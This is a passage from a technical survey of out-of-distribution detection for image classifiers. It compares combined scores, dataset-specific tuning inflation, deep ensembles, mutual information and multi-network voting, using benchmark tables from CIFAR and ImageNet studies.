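| CIFAR-10, near | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.7 | KNN, energy |
| CIFAR-10, far | 93.3 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 96.8 | KNN, GRAM, ViM |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.4 | 80.3 | 81.8 | 80.6 | entropy, GEN, relative Mahalanobis, ViM |
| CIFAR-100, far | 86.6 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 90.7 | KNN, GRAM, ODIN with ReAct, relative Mahalanobis |
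| ImageNet-200, near | 83.8 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 85.1 | KNN, entropy, max-logit with ASH, ODIN with ASH |
| ImageNet-200, far | 93.0 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 95.8 | energy with ASH, GEN with ReAct, max-logit with SCALE, ViM |

Sensitivity analysis did better on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and beam search did better on far-OOD data. On ImageNet-200 near-OOD data, the set chosen by beam search scored three points lower than one found using the random draws.

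The chosen sets are consistent with the formulas, since every set uses both the features and the logits, and none contains both plain max-logit and the plain energy score. KNN is in four of the six sets and ViM in three, but no score is in all six, so the table doesn't give a fixed set of scores to combine.

On CIFAR-10 near-OOD, the search paired KNN (90.7%) with the energy score (87.8%), but the pair did no better than KNN alone on the test images. The search returns a pair only if it beats the best single score on the selection images, so the pair's small advantage there disappeared on new images from the same datasets. If the scores were normally distributed and the copula worked like an equal-weight sum, a gain of zero would imply a conditional correlation of about 0.77.

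### Searching with proxy data

A designer who doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect can search for a combination of scores using other images from outside the training classes as proxies. OpenOOD supplies a set of images for this purpose with each benchmark. For ImageNet-200, the images come from the other 800 ImageNet classes.

Novello and colleagues used the proxies to draw up three shortlists: the 18 best pairs, 11 sets from sensitivity analysis and nine from beam search. They then used the real OOD selection images to choose from each shortlist. The next table gives the average gain across the six benchmarks from combining scores with copulas, in points of AUROC over the best single score.

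| Search strategy | Searching on the test datasets | Shortlisting on proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Beam search lost nearly all its gain. Sensitivity analysis kept most of its gain on average, but on ImageNet-200 far-OOD its best set reached only 92.6%, below the best single score. It still gained 2.8 points on ImageNet-200 near-OOD. The proxies may have been more useful for choosing scores there because they are photographs of objects much like the training classes.

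The right-hand column is still too optimistic for someone who has only proxies, because the final choice used the real OOD data. But the best single score was also chosen by comparing all 28 on the benchmark, which that person couldn't do either. A fairer test would use only proxies to choose both the combination and the single score.

### Learning the dataset instead of novelty

Splitting a collection of unfamiliar images into fitting and test sets guards against a detector memorising individual photographs, but not against it learning to recognise the collection. The images in both sets share features other than being unfamiliar. For example, a detector fitted on half of iNaturalist's plants could easily pass a test on the other half by flagging anything near the "daisy" class, but it would be useless on photographs of fabric.

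Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a reported gain comes from this. They split the ID evaluation images into halves $A$ and $B$, and each OOD dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then fitted every detector in two ways:

- The usual protocol fits on $A$ and $t_a$, so the detector has seen other images from the dataset it will face.
- The hold-out protocol fits on $A$ and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets, so the detector has seen nothing from dataset $t$.

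Both protocols test on $B$ and $t_b$. The only difference is which OOD data the fit used, so the gap between the two results measures the benefit of having seen the right dataset. Lee and Kang call the average gap the inflation:

$$I = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \left( \text{AUROC}_{\text{usual}}(t) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{hold-out}}(t) \right),$$

where $T$ is the benchmark's set of OOD datasets. They used 11 ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets, and six CIFAR-100 architectures with six.

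Their starting point is a score with nothing to tune. Let $d_c$ be an image's squared distance to the mean of class $c$, as Mahalanobis++ computes it. With the sign reversed so that familiar images score high, the score is

$$\text{VarRatio} = \log \text{Var}_c\, d_c - \log \min_c d_c.$$

The score is high when an image lies close to one class and its distances to the classes vary widely. The score averaged 89.1% AUROC on ImageNet, compared with 87.3% for Mahalanobis++, so it is a strong baseline.

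Lee and Kang's main fitted detectors are weighted sums of up to 13 simple scores, which they call channels. They fit the weights with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. The paper's main text describes the channels as functions of the class distances, but its appendix shows that five come from the logits, including the energy score and the gap between the two largest logits. The most flexible detectors use the features directly, after whitening rescales them to vary equally in every direction within the classes.

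The table gives AUROC, in per cent, under both protocols.

| What the fit adjusts | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| Weights of 2 channels | 89.22 | 88.47 | 81.30 | 79.32 |
| Weights of 13 channels | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network on 13 channels | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
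| Weights of all whitened features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, fitting 13 weights appears to gain 3.0 points over VarRatio, but the gain is only 1.0 point on a dataset left out of the fit. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 4.4 points becomes a loss of 0.4. The 13-channel detector's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 also rises from 63.9% on the datasets used for fitting to 74.6% on held-out datasets, slightly worse than VarRatio's 72.7%.

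A combination with large inflation can still perform well on held-out data. The weighted sum of whitened features, in the last row, has large inflation on both benchmarks. Its held-out AUROC on ImageNet is still the best in the table, but on CIFAR-100 it is six points below that of the score that required no fitting. A reader who saw only the reported figures would choose it on both benchmarks.

### Why the fitted weights don't transfer

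Even with only two scores, weights fitted on one dataset can do worse on another than a single score does. On Shin and Kim's ResNet-50, max-logit has an AUROC of 88.4% on Textures and 72.5% on SSB-hard, while KNN has 97.5% and 59.5%. The combined results below assume that both scores are normally distributed and, for simplicity, uncorrelated within each group. Weights fitted on Textures favour KNN and give an AUROC of 98.9% there. Weights fitted on SSB-hard put about 2.5 times as much weight on max-logit as on KNN. These weights give 96.7% on Textures, which is worse than KNN alone.

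Lee and Kang derive a general formula for this loss. List the separations of all the scores on dataset $t$ as a vector $\Delta_t$. If the scores are uncorrelated, the best weights point in the same direction as $\Delta_t$ and the combined separation equals its length. Weights fitted on other datasets point in a different direction, at an angle $\theta_t$, and reach only $\|\Delta_t\| \cos\theta_t$. The loss is therefore

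$$\|\Delta_t\| \,(1 - \cos\theta_t).$$

In the example, the length is 3.25 and the cosine is 0.80, so the separation falls to 3.25 × 0.80 = 2.60. The same formula holds for correlated scores if we account for the covariance when computing lengths and angles. We can compute both factors from the fitting data alone. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the predicted loss had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured loss.

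The angle depends heavily on whether the detector can identify which class an image resembles. Lee and Kang tested this by giving the same fitting method an image's distances to all classes, either in class order or sorted from smallest to largest. Both versions contain the same numbers, but sorting hides which distance belongs to which class. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with class order and 3.1 without it. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8. Class order increased the inflation on all 17 networks.

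The number of fitted parameters mattered much less. On ImageNet, replacing the 13 weights with a 540,000-parameter neural network on the same channels raised the inflation from 1.9 to 3.6 points and barely changed the held-out AUROC. Ordinary overfitting to individual images is therefore not the main cause of the inflation.

With sorted distances on CIFAR-100, the held-out AUROC rose from 76.4% when the fit used one other OOD dataset to 80.0% when it used five, and had not levelled off.

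The hold-out protocol may be somewhat too harsh on ImageNet. It pools images from the other datasets, and SSB-hard supplies 56% of all the OOD images. Many SSB-hard photographs contain ImageNet objects, so a fit on the pool partly learns to flag those objects as OOD. When Lee and Kang gave each dataset equal influence, the inflation for sorted distances fell from 3.1 to 2.3 points.

### One constant on a validation set

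Choosing a constant on a designated OOD dataset is a common form of tuning, and in one case it did not inflate the results. MahaVar, a 2026 detector, multiplies the variance of the class distances by $\alpha$, its only tunable constant, and subtracts the nearest class distance. Higher scores again mean more familiar inputs. For such tuning, OpenOOD designates OpenImage-O as the OOD dataset for ImageNet, and TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100. When Lee and Kang chose $\alpha$ on these datasets, the average AUROC differed from the hold-out result by 0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100.

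Part of the reason is that $\alpha$ is tuned only on the designated dataset, which is one of the five ImageNet test sets and one of the six for CIFAR-100, so the other test sets are already new data. When Lee and Kang instead tuned $\alpha$ separately on each test set, the inflation was 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. A single constant also gives little flexibility to fit a particular dataset, because it can only shift the balance between two quantities that both ignore class order.

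Tuning did little harm but brought little gain. The tuned detector was 0.3 points better than the untuned VarRatio on ImageNet and 0.1 points worse on CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang's conclusion that every more flexible fit "fails" is fair for CIFAR-100 but too strong for ImageNet, where fitting 13 weights still gained a point on held-out datasets.

### Which published gains are at risk

Novello and colleagues fitted their combination rules on ID data alone, so the rules could not be tuned to any OOD dataset. But they chose which scores to combine using half of the images from each test dataset, so that choice could be tuned to those datasets. If two-thirds of the copulas' average gain of 2.7 points were specific to those datasets, as on ImageNet with 13 channels, about 0.9 points would remain.

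That figure is only an illustration, because Lee and Kang fitted continuous weights, whereas Novello and colleagues chose up to four scores from a list. The 13 channels include the energy score but not KNN, ViM, GEN or GRAM. A version with 17 channels on ImageNet does include a nearest-neighbour distance, and its gain over VarRatio shrank from 3.8 points to 1.4. Extending the result to other combinations of common scores is a plausible inference. Most of these scores don't indicate which class an image resembles, so they should behave more like the channels than like raw features. The failure of beam search on proxy data also supports this inference, and it involves these same scores.

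The original Mahalanobis detector learned a weight for each layer from ID and OOD images, with separate weights for each OOD dataset. The large improvement reported from combining layers is therefore more clearly at risk of not carrying over to other data. ODIN also used OOD samples to choose its temperature and pixel shift, but these are only two constants.

CORE and PLUS avoid this kind of inflation because they standardise their terms on ID data and use weights fixed in advance. The constants in ViM and SIRC also come from ID data. Lee and Kang list the multiple-testing procedure of Magesh and colleagues alongside the fits they criticise, but that procedure computes its p-values from ID calibration images alone.

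Using only ID data in the final formula does not fully prevent overfitting to the benchmark, because researchers usually try several designs and publish the one that does best on it. MME, for example, multiplies components with fixed rules, but someone had to choose the components and how to alter the features for each. A test on a dataset released after the method would show whether such choices favoured the benchmark.

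### Fusions tuned with and without OOD labels

In one direct comparison, combinations that used only ID data did better than one tuned with OOD labels. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) built a detector from three signals: an energy score, the prediction's sensitivity to small changes in the features, and its sensitivity to flipping or cropping the image. They used ID images to set the scale of each signal. For each new image, the detector gives more weight to whichever signal is furthest into its unusual range.

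They compared it with trios of existing detectors on four ImageNet networks. The test inputs were ImageNet photographs that ten attacks had altered to make the classifier fail, so the results concern adversarial inputs, not pictures of unfamiliar things. The table gives the average AUROC and the AUROC on the worst of the four networks, in per cent.

| Combination | Average | Worst network | Data used |
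|---|---|---|---|
| GEN, KNN, MSP | 66.8 | 61.1 | ID only |
| TriScore | 65.8 | 62.1 | ID only |
| Logistic regression | 63.4 | 59.2 | ID and labelled OOD |
| GEN, GradNorm, MSP | 63.2 | 59.1 | ID only |
| GEN, ViM, GradNorm | 62.6 | 57.5 | ID only |
| Energy, GradNorm, KNN | 60.8 | 58.0 | ID only |

Gursoy and Mansard trained the logistic regression on half of each OOD set and tested it on the other half, which should have favoured it. It still scored more than three points below the best trio and no higher than the best single detector, which averaged 63.5%. They don't say which scores it combined, so the comparison can't isolate the value of OOD labels, but it does show that having labels doesn't guarantee a better combination.

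The leading trio also benefited from a choice made after seeing the results. Gursoy and Mansard tried three ways of combining the scores in each trio and reported the best result. For GEN, KNN and MSP, combining ranks was the only method that beat TriScore; averaging standardised scores did not.

Combining the three new signals worked less well on natural OOD images. TriScore averaged 82.7% over the same networks, and seven single detectors did better, including GEN at 86.2%. An equal-weight average of the three signals reached 82.9%, so the adaptive weights didn't help there either.

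TriScore also chooses its two temperature settings without OOD data, by minimising the variance of the equal-weight average on ID images. That variance rises with the correlations between the signals, so this selects the settings with the lowest total correlation within the ID data. The rule is reasonable for choosing among four versions of the same signals, but it would favour random noise if used to choose the signals themselves, as would any criterion based on diversity alone.

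### A small labelled sample from the new domain

ID data alone cannot show that a detector ranks OOD inputs as more in-distribution than ID inputs. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) reports this reversal with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A detector that compares an image with the names of the known classes had an AUROC of 97.7% with everyday photographs as ID data and iNaturalist images as OOD data. On microscope images of bowel tissue, with some tissue types as ID and others as OOD, its AUROC was 31.2%. The energy score's AUROC fell from 98.5% to 43.6%, while the Mahalanobis score's fell only from 93.1% to 79.6%.

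SABRE measures each detector's AUROC, $A$, on a small labelled sample from the new domain and gives the detector the weight

$$w = \max(0,\ 2A - 1).$$

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets zero. Language models then choose up to three of the nine detectors to run on each image. The table gives results on the bowel tissue.

| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC |
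|---|---|---|
| Strongest detector alone | 1 | 79.9% |
| All nine, weighted | 9 | 78.7% |
| Random choice, weighted | 2.3 | 76.6% |
| SABRE | 2.6 | 76.3% |
| All nine, equal weights | 9 | 68.6% |

A random choice of detectors did as well as the language models' choice, so the improvement comes from the weights. But even the weighted combination of all nine didn't reach the best single detector. Wisell and Sekeh's labelled sample gives a good indication of which detector that is, because it already provides an AUROC for each one, although they say a deployed system cannot know this in advance. With 75 ID and 75 OOD images, an AUROC near 80% has a standard error of roughly four points, which is too large to rank the leading detectors but small enough to separate them from the ones that fail. Running only the detector with the highest AUROC on the sample would be simpler than combining them,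 but the paper doesn't report how well that does.

The labelled OOD images also show the same tissue types as the test images, as is usual in Lee and Kang's protocol, so the weights might do less well on tissue types missing from the sample. Ruling out detectors that do worse than chance is probably safer than relying on the exact weights.

### A selection procedure

The evidence supports a cautious procedure that uses OOD data mainly to reject bad choices:

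1. Start with a few scores that are known to work on the type of network in use, and include at least one based on logits and one based on features. On a transformer, for example, Mahalanobis++ and GEN are reasonable candidates and ASH is not.
2. Compute the correlations between the scores on ID images. Use them only to drop near-duplicates among scores that already detect well.
3. Without any OOD data, standardise two to four of the scores on ID images and add them with equal weights, or weights fixed in advance. Don't fit the weights.
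4. If OOD data are available, collect several datasets that differ from one another and resemble what the detector might meet. Drop any score that falls below chance on them.
5. Set one dataset aside. Use the others to choose the best combination from a short list and, separately, the best single score. Compare the two on the dataset set aside, then repeat with each dataset in turn.
6. Use the combination only if it beats the single score on average and doesn't lose badly on any one dataset. Otherwise use the single score.
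7. Set the threshold on ID images that played no part in the earlier steps.

Step 5 takes little compute once the scores are stored. With five datasets and all 378 pairs, it requires fewer than 2,000 rounds of selection tests, each covering the four remaining datasets. It also makes the comparison fair, because the combination and the single score are both tested on data that wasn't used to select them.

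## Combining several networks instead of several scores

No combination of scores can separate two images that have the same features in a network. A second network may separate them, because their features can differ there. So even a single score, such as the energy score, can be wrong on different images in each network.

The standard way to get several networks is to train a deep ensemble. Its members share an architecture and training set and differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images.

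### One score on five networks

*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) trained five copies of DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. Their accuracies were within 0.3 points of one another, but their OOD detection varied much more. The table gives the FPR95 on iNaturalist, in per cent. RankFeat removes the strongest single component of the features before the network computes its logits.

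| Score | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 58.4 | 55.7 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Energy score | 56.2 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| RankFeat | 66.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 84.7 | 46.6 |

The energy score beats RankFeat by 31 points on network 4 and loses to it by 14 points on network 5. A benchmark that tests one set of weights per architecture could therefore rank these two detectors either way, depending on the seed.

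Large differences in FPR95 might only mean that some networks are worse than others. A stricter test is whether merging the networks beats the best of them. Fang and colleagues averaged the logits of several networks, or their features for scores that need features, and computed the score from the average. These are the FPR95s averaged over four OOD datasets:

| Score | Average single network | Best single network | Four networks merged |
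|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.0 | 65.4 | 63.9 |
| Energy score | 56.2 | 54.2 | 50.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.4 | 75.3 | 71.8 |
| RankFeat | 55.4 | 43.1 | 37.7 |

The merged networks beat the best single network for all four scores, by 1.5 to 5.4 points, so the networks must make some different errors. Merging also removes the risk of deploying a network trained from a seed that happens to perform poorly, which is the larger benefit for RankFeat.

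### Three ways to merge networks

There are three common ways to merge networks. One can average their probabilities and compute the score from the result, average their logits and do the same, or compute a score on each network and average the scores. The choice can change the ranking, even when the score is MSP throughout. In this invented example, two networks each produce three logits for three images:

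| Image | Logits, network 1 | Logits, network 2 | Averaged probabilities | Averaged logits | Averaged scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0, 0) | (0, 6, 0) | 49.9% | 48.8% | 99.5% |
| B | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 78.7% | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| C | (10, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 55.3% | 97.6% | 89.3% |

Averaging probabilities puts image B first, averaging logits puts C first, and averaging scores puts A first. Both networks are confident about A but choose different classes. Averaging the scores hides this conflict because each score measures only its network's confidence. On C, the first network's logit of 10 dominates the average logits. Its probability has less influence on the average probabilities because it can't exceed 100%.

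The energy score behaves similarly. It is convex in the logits, so the energy score of the averaged logits never exceeds the average of the separate energy scores. The two are equal if the networks' logits differ only by a constant. For image A, the energy score of the averaged logits is 3.7, and the average of the separate scores is 6.0. Averaging the logits therefore penalizes disagreement between the networks, unlike averaging the scores.

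*Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues, 2023) compared two of these rules while testing a new training method, SDDE. During training, SDDE computes a saliency map for each network, which marks the parts of the image that most affect its prediction. It penalizes the networks for relying on the same parts. The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, in per cent, for ordinary ensembles with MSP on averaged probabilities, ordinary ensembles with max-logit on averaged logits, and SDDE with max-logit.

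| Training data | Ordinary, probabilities | Ordinary, logits | SDDE, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1 / 93.6 | 91.7 / 94.4 | 91.9 / 94.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.6 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 82.0 | 83.7 / 82.4 |
| ImageNet | 75.0 / 82.7 | 75.2 / 85.8 | 75.3 / 86.0 |

Dereka and colleagues' main comparison is between SDDE using logits and ordinary ensembles using probabilities. On ImageNet, SDDE leads by 3.3 points on far-OOD detection in this comparison, but by only 0.2 points when both use logits. The saliency penalty clearly helped only on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it raised near-OOD AUROC by almost three points when both methods used the same rule.

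The other 3.1 points on ImageNet may not come from averaging logits either, because the score changed from MSP to max-logit at the same time. On Shin and Kim's single ResNet-50, that change alone improved results by 4.4 points on far-OOD data.

### Disagreement as a score

Ensembles suggest another score, which is how much the members disagree. The idea is that training makes the networks agree on familiar images, while nothing makes them agree elsewhere. The usual measure is mutual information. With $M$ networks, where network $m$ gives the probabilities $p^{(m)}$ and $H$ is entropy,

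$$\text{MI} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^{(m)}\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\!\left(p^{(m)}\right).$$

Suppose two networks classify an image into one of two classes. If one gives 100% to the first class and the other gives 100% to the second, the averaged probabilities are 50% each, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network's own entropy is zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. If both networks instead give 50% to each class, the entropy of the average and the average of the entropies are both 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. By this score, an image on which all the networks are equally uncertain therefore looks as familiar as one they all confidently assign to the same class.

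Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that this matters in practice. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200 and tested them on nine OOD datasets:

| Score | Networks | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Energy score | 1 | 47.7% | 88.6% |
| Mutual information | 5 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
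| Average entropy | 5 | 57.5% | 88.1% |
| Average energy score | 5 | 43.4% | 90.2% |

Mutual information from five networks did worse than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was 90.1%, compared with 59.2% for the single network's entropy. Xia and Bouganis explain that OOD images usually make each network unsure, so the networks rarely disagree confidently. Mutual information did best only on ImageNet-O, whose compilers selected images that a ResNet classifies confidently.

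Averaging the energy score did help, however, so it matters how a detector uses diversity. It can treat disagreement among the networks as evidence that an image is unfamiliar, or it can average scores whose errors differ so that some of the errors cancel.

For example, suppose two networks give an ID image energy scores of 10 and 14, and an OOD image scores of 11 and 9. Only the second network ranks the images correctly, but the average scores, 12 for the ID image and 10 for the OOD image, are also in the right order. The two networks disagree more on the ID image, so a detector that flagged disagreement would flag that image instead of the OOD one.

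Xia and Bouganis use Jensen's inequality to argue for averaging. If each score is rescaled into a probability of being OOD, the log loss of the average is no higher than the mean log loss of the members. This doesn't guarantee that the average beats the best member or has a higher AUROC, so the measured improvement is stronger evidence for averaging.

In the same table, one network with the energy score had an FPR95 almost ten points lower than five networks with average entropy. Using all five networks with the energy score lowered FPR95 by another 4.3 points and raised AUROC by 1.6 points.

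That AUROC gain implies a conditional correlation of about 0.84 between the energy scores of different networks, using the formula linking correlation to gain and assuming normally distributed scores of equal quality. The same kind of estimate gave about 0.4 for KNN, GRAM and ViM on a single network trained on CIFAR-10. Combining five energy scores would then remove as much noise as combining 1.15 independent ones, while combining the three different scores would remove as much as combining 1.7. The comparison is rough because the datasets and scores differ, but it suggests that changing the seed may diversify errors less than changing the score.

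### Networks trained for different tasks

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble*, argue that networks trained by the same criterion are too alike. They measure this with a Self-Coupling Index, computed in three steps:

1. A small sample of training images determines a linear map, plus an offset, that turns the second network's features into the first network's as closely as possible.
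2. The map converts the second network's features for all the test images.
3. An optimal-transport calculation matches the converted features to the first network's features at the lowest total cost. The index is high if most images match themselves.

For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the index was 0.83 to 0.88 when both networks had the same training criterion, and 0.09 to 0.21 when the criteria differed. Training two networks on different samples of the data hardly lowered the index.

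Xu and colleagues therefore combine three networks, each trained with a different criterion. The first is trained with the usual classification loss. The second uses SimCLR, which ignores labels and pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image. The third uses SupCon, which pulls together the features of images of the same class. They average the features of the three networks and apply KNN to the result. The table shows results over five OOD datasets with CIFAR-10 as the training data. Three of the averages printed in the paper don't match the figures they are meant to average, so the table uses recalculated values.

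| Networks | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One, usual loss | 30.8% | 94.2% |
| One, SimCLR | 37.3% | 92.3% |
| One, SupCon | 11.1% | 97.9% |
| Three, usual loss | 27.8% | 94.6% |
| Three, SupCon | 9.3% | 98.1% |
| One of each | 5.6% | 98.7% |

The mixed ensemble's FPR95 is 22 points lower than that of three ordinary networks, but a single SupCon network already accounts for most of this difference. Compared with three SupCon networks, the mixed ensemble's FPR95 is 3.7 points lower, which is still a substantial gain, even though two of its three members are much weaker than the networks they replace. On ImageNet, its FPR95 is 30.7%, compared with 35.7% for three SupCon networks.

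These results support mixing training criteria, but two detectors with a high Self-Coupling Index may still make different errors. The index first removes any difference that a linear map can undo, and such a map can change the distances that KNN uses. Fang and colleagues' five networks shared a training criterion, yet their FPR95 differed by up to 41 points with the same score and OOD dataset. A low index alone doesn't make a network worth adding, since a useless network would probably have one too. Xu and colleagues therefore choose networks with both a low index and a low classification loss.

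### Voting across a zoo of networks

A collection of pretrained networks, often called a model zoo, can provide more variety without new training. ZODE, which Xue, He and colleagues (2024) describe in *Enhancing the Power of OOD Detection via Sample-Aware Model Selection*, computes the same score on every network and converts each result to a p-value. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across the networks, much as Magesh and colleagues apply a version of it across scores.

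If seven independent detectors each flag 5% of ID images, the "either" rule would flag 30% of them. ZODE is stricter when only one of the seven networks flags an image. That network's p-value must be at most 0.71%, whereas if all seven flag the image, each p-value need only be at most 5%. The guarantee assumes independent scores, and these networks' scores are not independent, but in the CIFAR-10 tests ZODE accepted between 94.96% and 95.07% of ID images, close to the target of 95%.

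The CIFAR-10 zoo contained five sizes of ResNet, a DenseNet, and a ResNet-18 with contrastive training, the family of methods that includes SimCLR and SupCon. With KNN as the score, ZODE had an average FPR95 of 3.8%. The best existing method in the comparison, KNN on a contrastively trained ResNet-18, had 11.1%. The zoo included a network of that kind, so the improvement didn't come just from adding a stronger member. An earlier version of the work, *Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (2022), reported OOD images that only one network in the zoo could detect.

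Fang and colleagues compared ZODE with their own rule, which averages the logits, on the same sets of DenseNets. With four networks and the energy score on ImageNet, averaging the logits had an FPR95 of 50.6%, compared with 56.8% for ZODE, but the AUROCs were almost equal, at 89.0% and 88.7%. For MSP, ZODE's AUROC was 0.9 points higher. Averaging logits therefore looks better near the usual threshold, but it requires networks with the same list of classes, whereas p-values can combine networks whose outputs have nothing else in common.

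### Many heads on one network

A last-layer ensemble is meant to provide the benefit of several networks from one forward pass. It consists of several output layers, or heads, trained on one network's fixed features. All the heads therefore miss whatever those features fail to capture. They also tend to converge to nearly the same function, which leaves little disagreement to measure.

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026) counter this with a penalty that makes the heads' internal activations less correlated. They tested 32 heads on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using mutual information as the score, and compared this with ordinary scores from the same network. The figures are AUROCs in per cent.

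| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary heads | 81.2 | 85.8 |
| 32 heads with the penalty | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| MSP | 85.9 | 90.9 |
| Energy score | 85.3 | 91.5 |
| KNN | 88.7 | 93.4 |

The penalty improves the heads a good deal, but only to about the level of MSP, which needs no extra heads. KNN is clearly better than both.

More disagreement didn't always help. On a smaller network with ten heads, the penalty made the predictions about 170 times as varied as those of heads with decorrelated weights, yet near-OOD AUROC fell from 64.4% to 59.1%. Gillis and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's weak features. Ten separately trained copies of that network, also scored by mutual information, reached a far-OOD AUROC of 67.2%, compared with 72.3% for MSP on one copy. This result agrees with Xia and Bouganis's finding that disagreement is a poor score.

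Heads may be more useful when a detector averages them. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) tests this on satellite and aerial images with spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses. The heads are trained to disagree on blurred images, but the score is MSP. With three networks and five heads on each, this raised AUROC by 2.0 and 1.3 points on two OOD datasets for one architecture, and by less than one point for another.

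### What each route costs

Computing several scores from one network usually takes one forward pass and a little arithmetic, though ODIN also needs a backward pass and KNN needs a search through stored features. An ensemble of five networks needs five forward passes, as well as five training runs unless pretrained networks are available.

Running the networks in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. Xu and colleagues ran three ResNet-18s at once on a single graphics processor in 9.4 milliseconds, compared with 9.3 for one. They also trained a single network to imitate their mixed ensemble, a technique called distillation. The distilled network had an FPR95 of 8.2%, better than any of the three members, and needed only one network's computation to run, although all three members had to be trained first.

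The extra networks also improve the classifier, which combining scores doesn't do. Xia and Bouganis's ensemble lowered the classification error from 19.0% to 16.3%. Someone who already runs an ensemble for accuracy can average its energy scores with almost no extra computation.

None of these studies compares several scores from one network with one score from several networks using equal compute. The closest experiments compare several small networks with one larger network that has about as many parameters, using the same score on both. Fang and colleagues found that three DenseNet-121s did better than one ResNet-50 on ImageNet with the energy score, averaging an FPR95 of 51.3% against 57.9%. On CIFAR-10 the larger network did better, with 30.9% against 41.2% for three ResNet-18s. It also had the better average for the other four scores they tested on CIFAR-10.

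Equal parameter counts don't mean equal computation, and these experiments also change the architecture. A fairer test would fix the total computation per image and compare one large network using three or four complementary scores against several smaller networks using the best single score. It should also include smaller networks with two scores each, since the two approaches can be combined.
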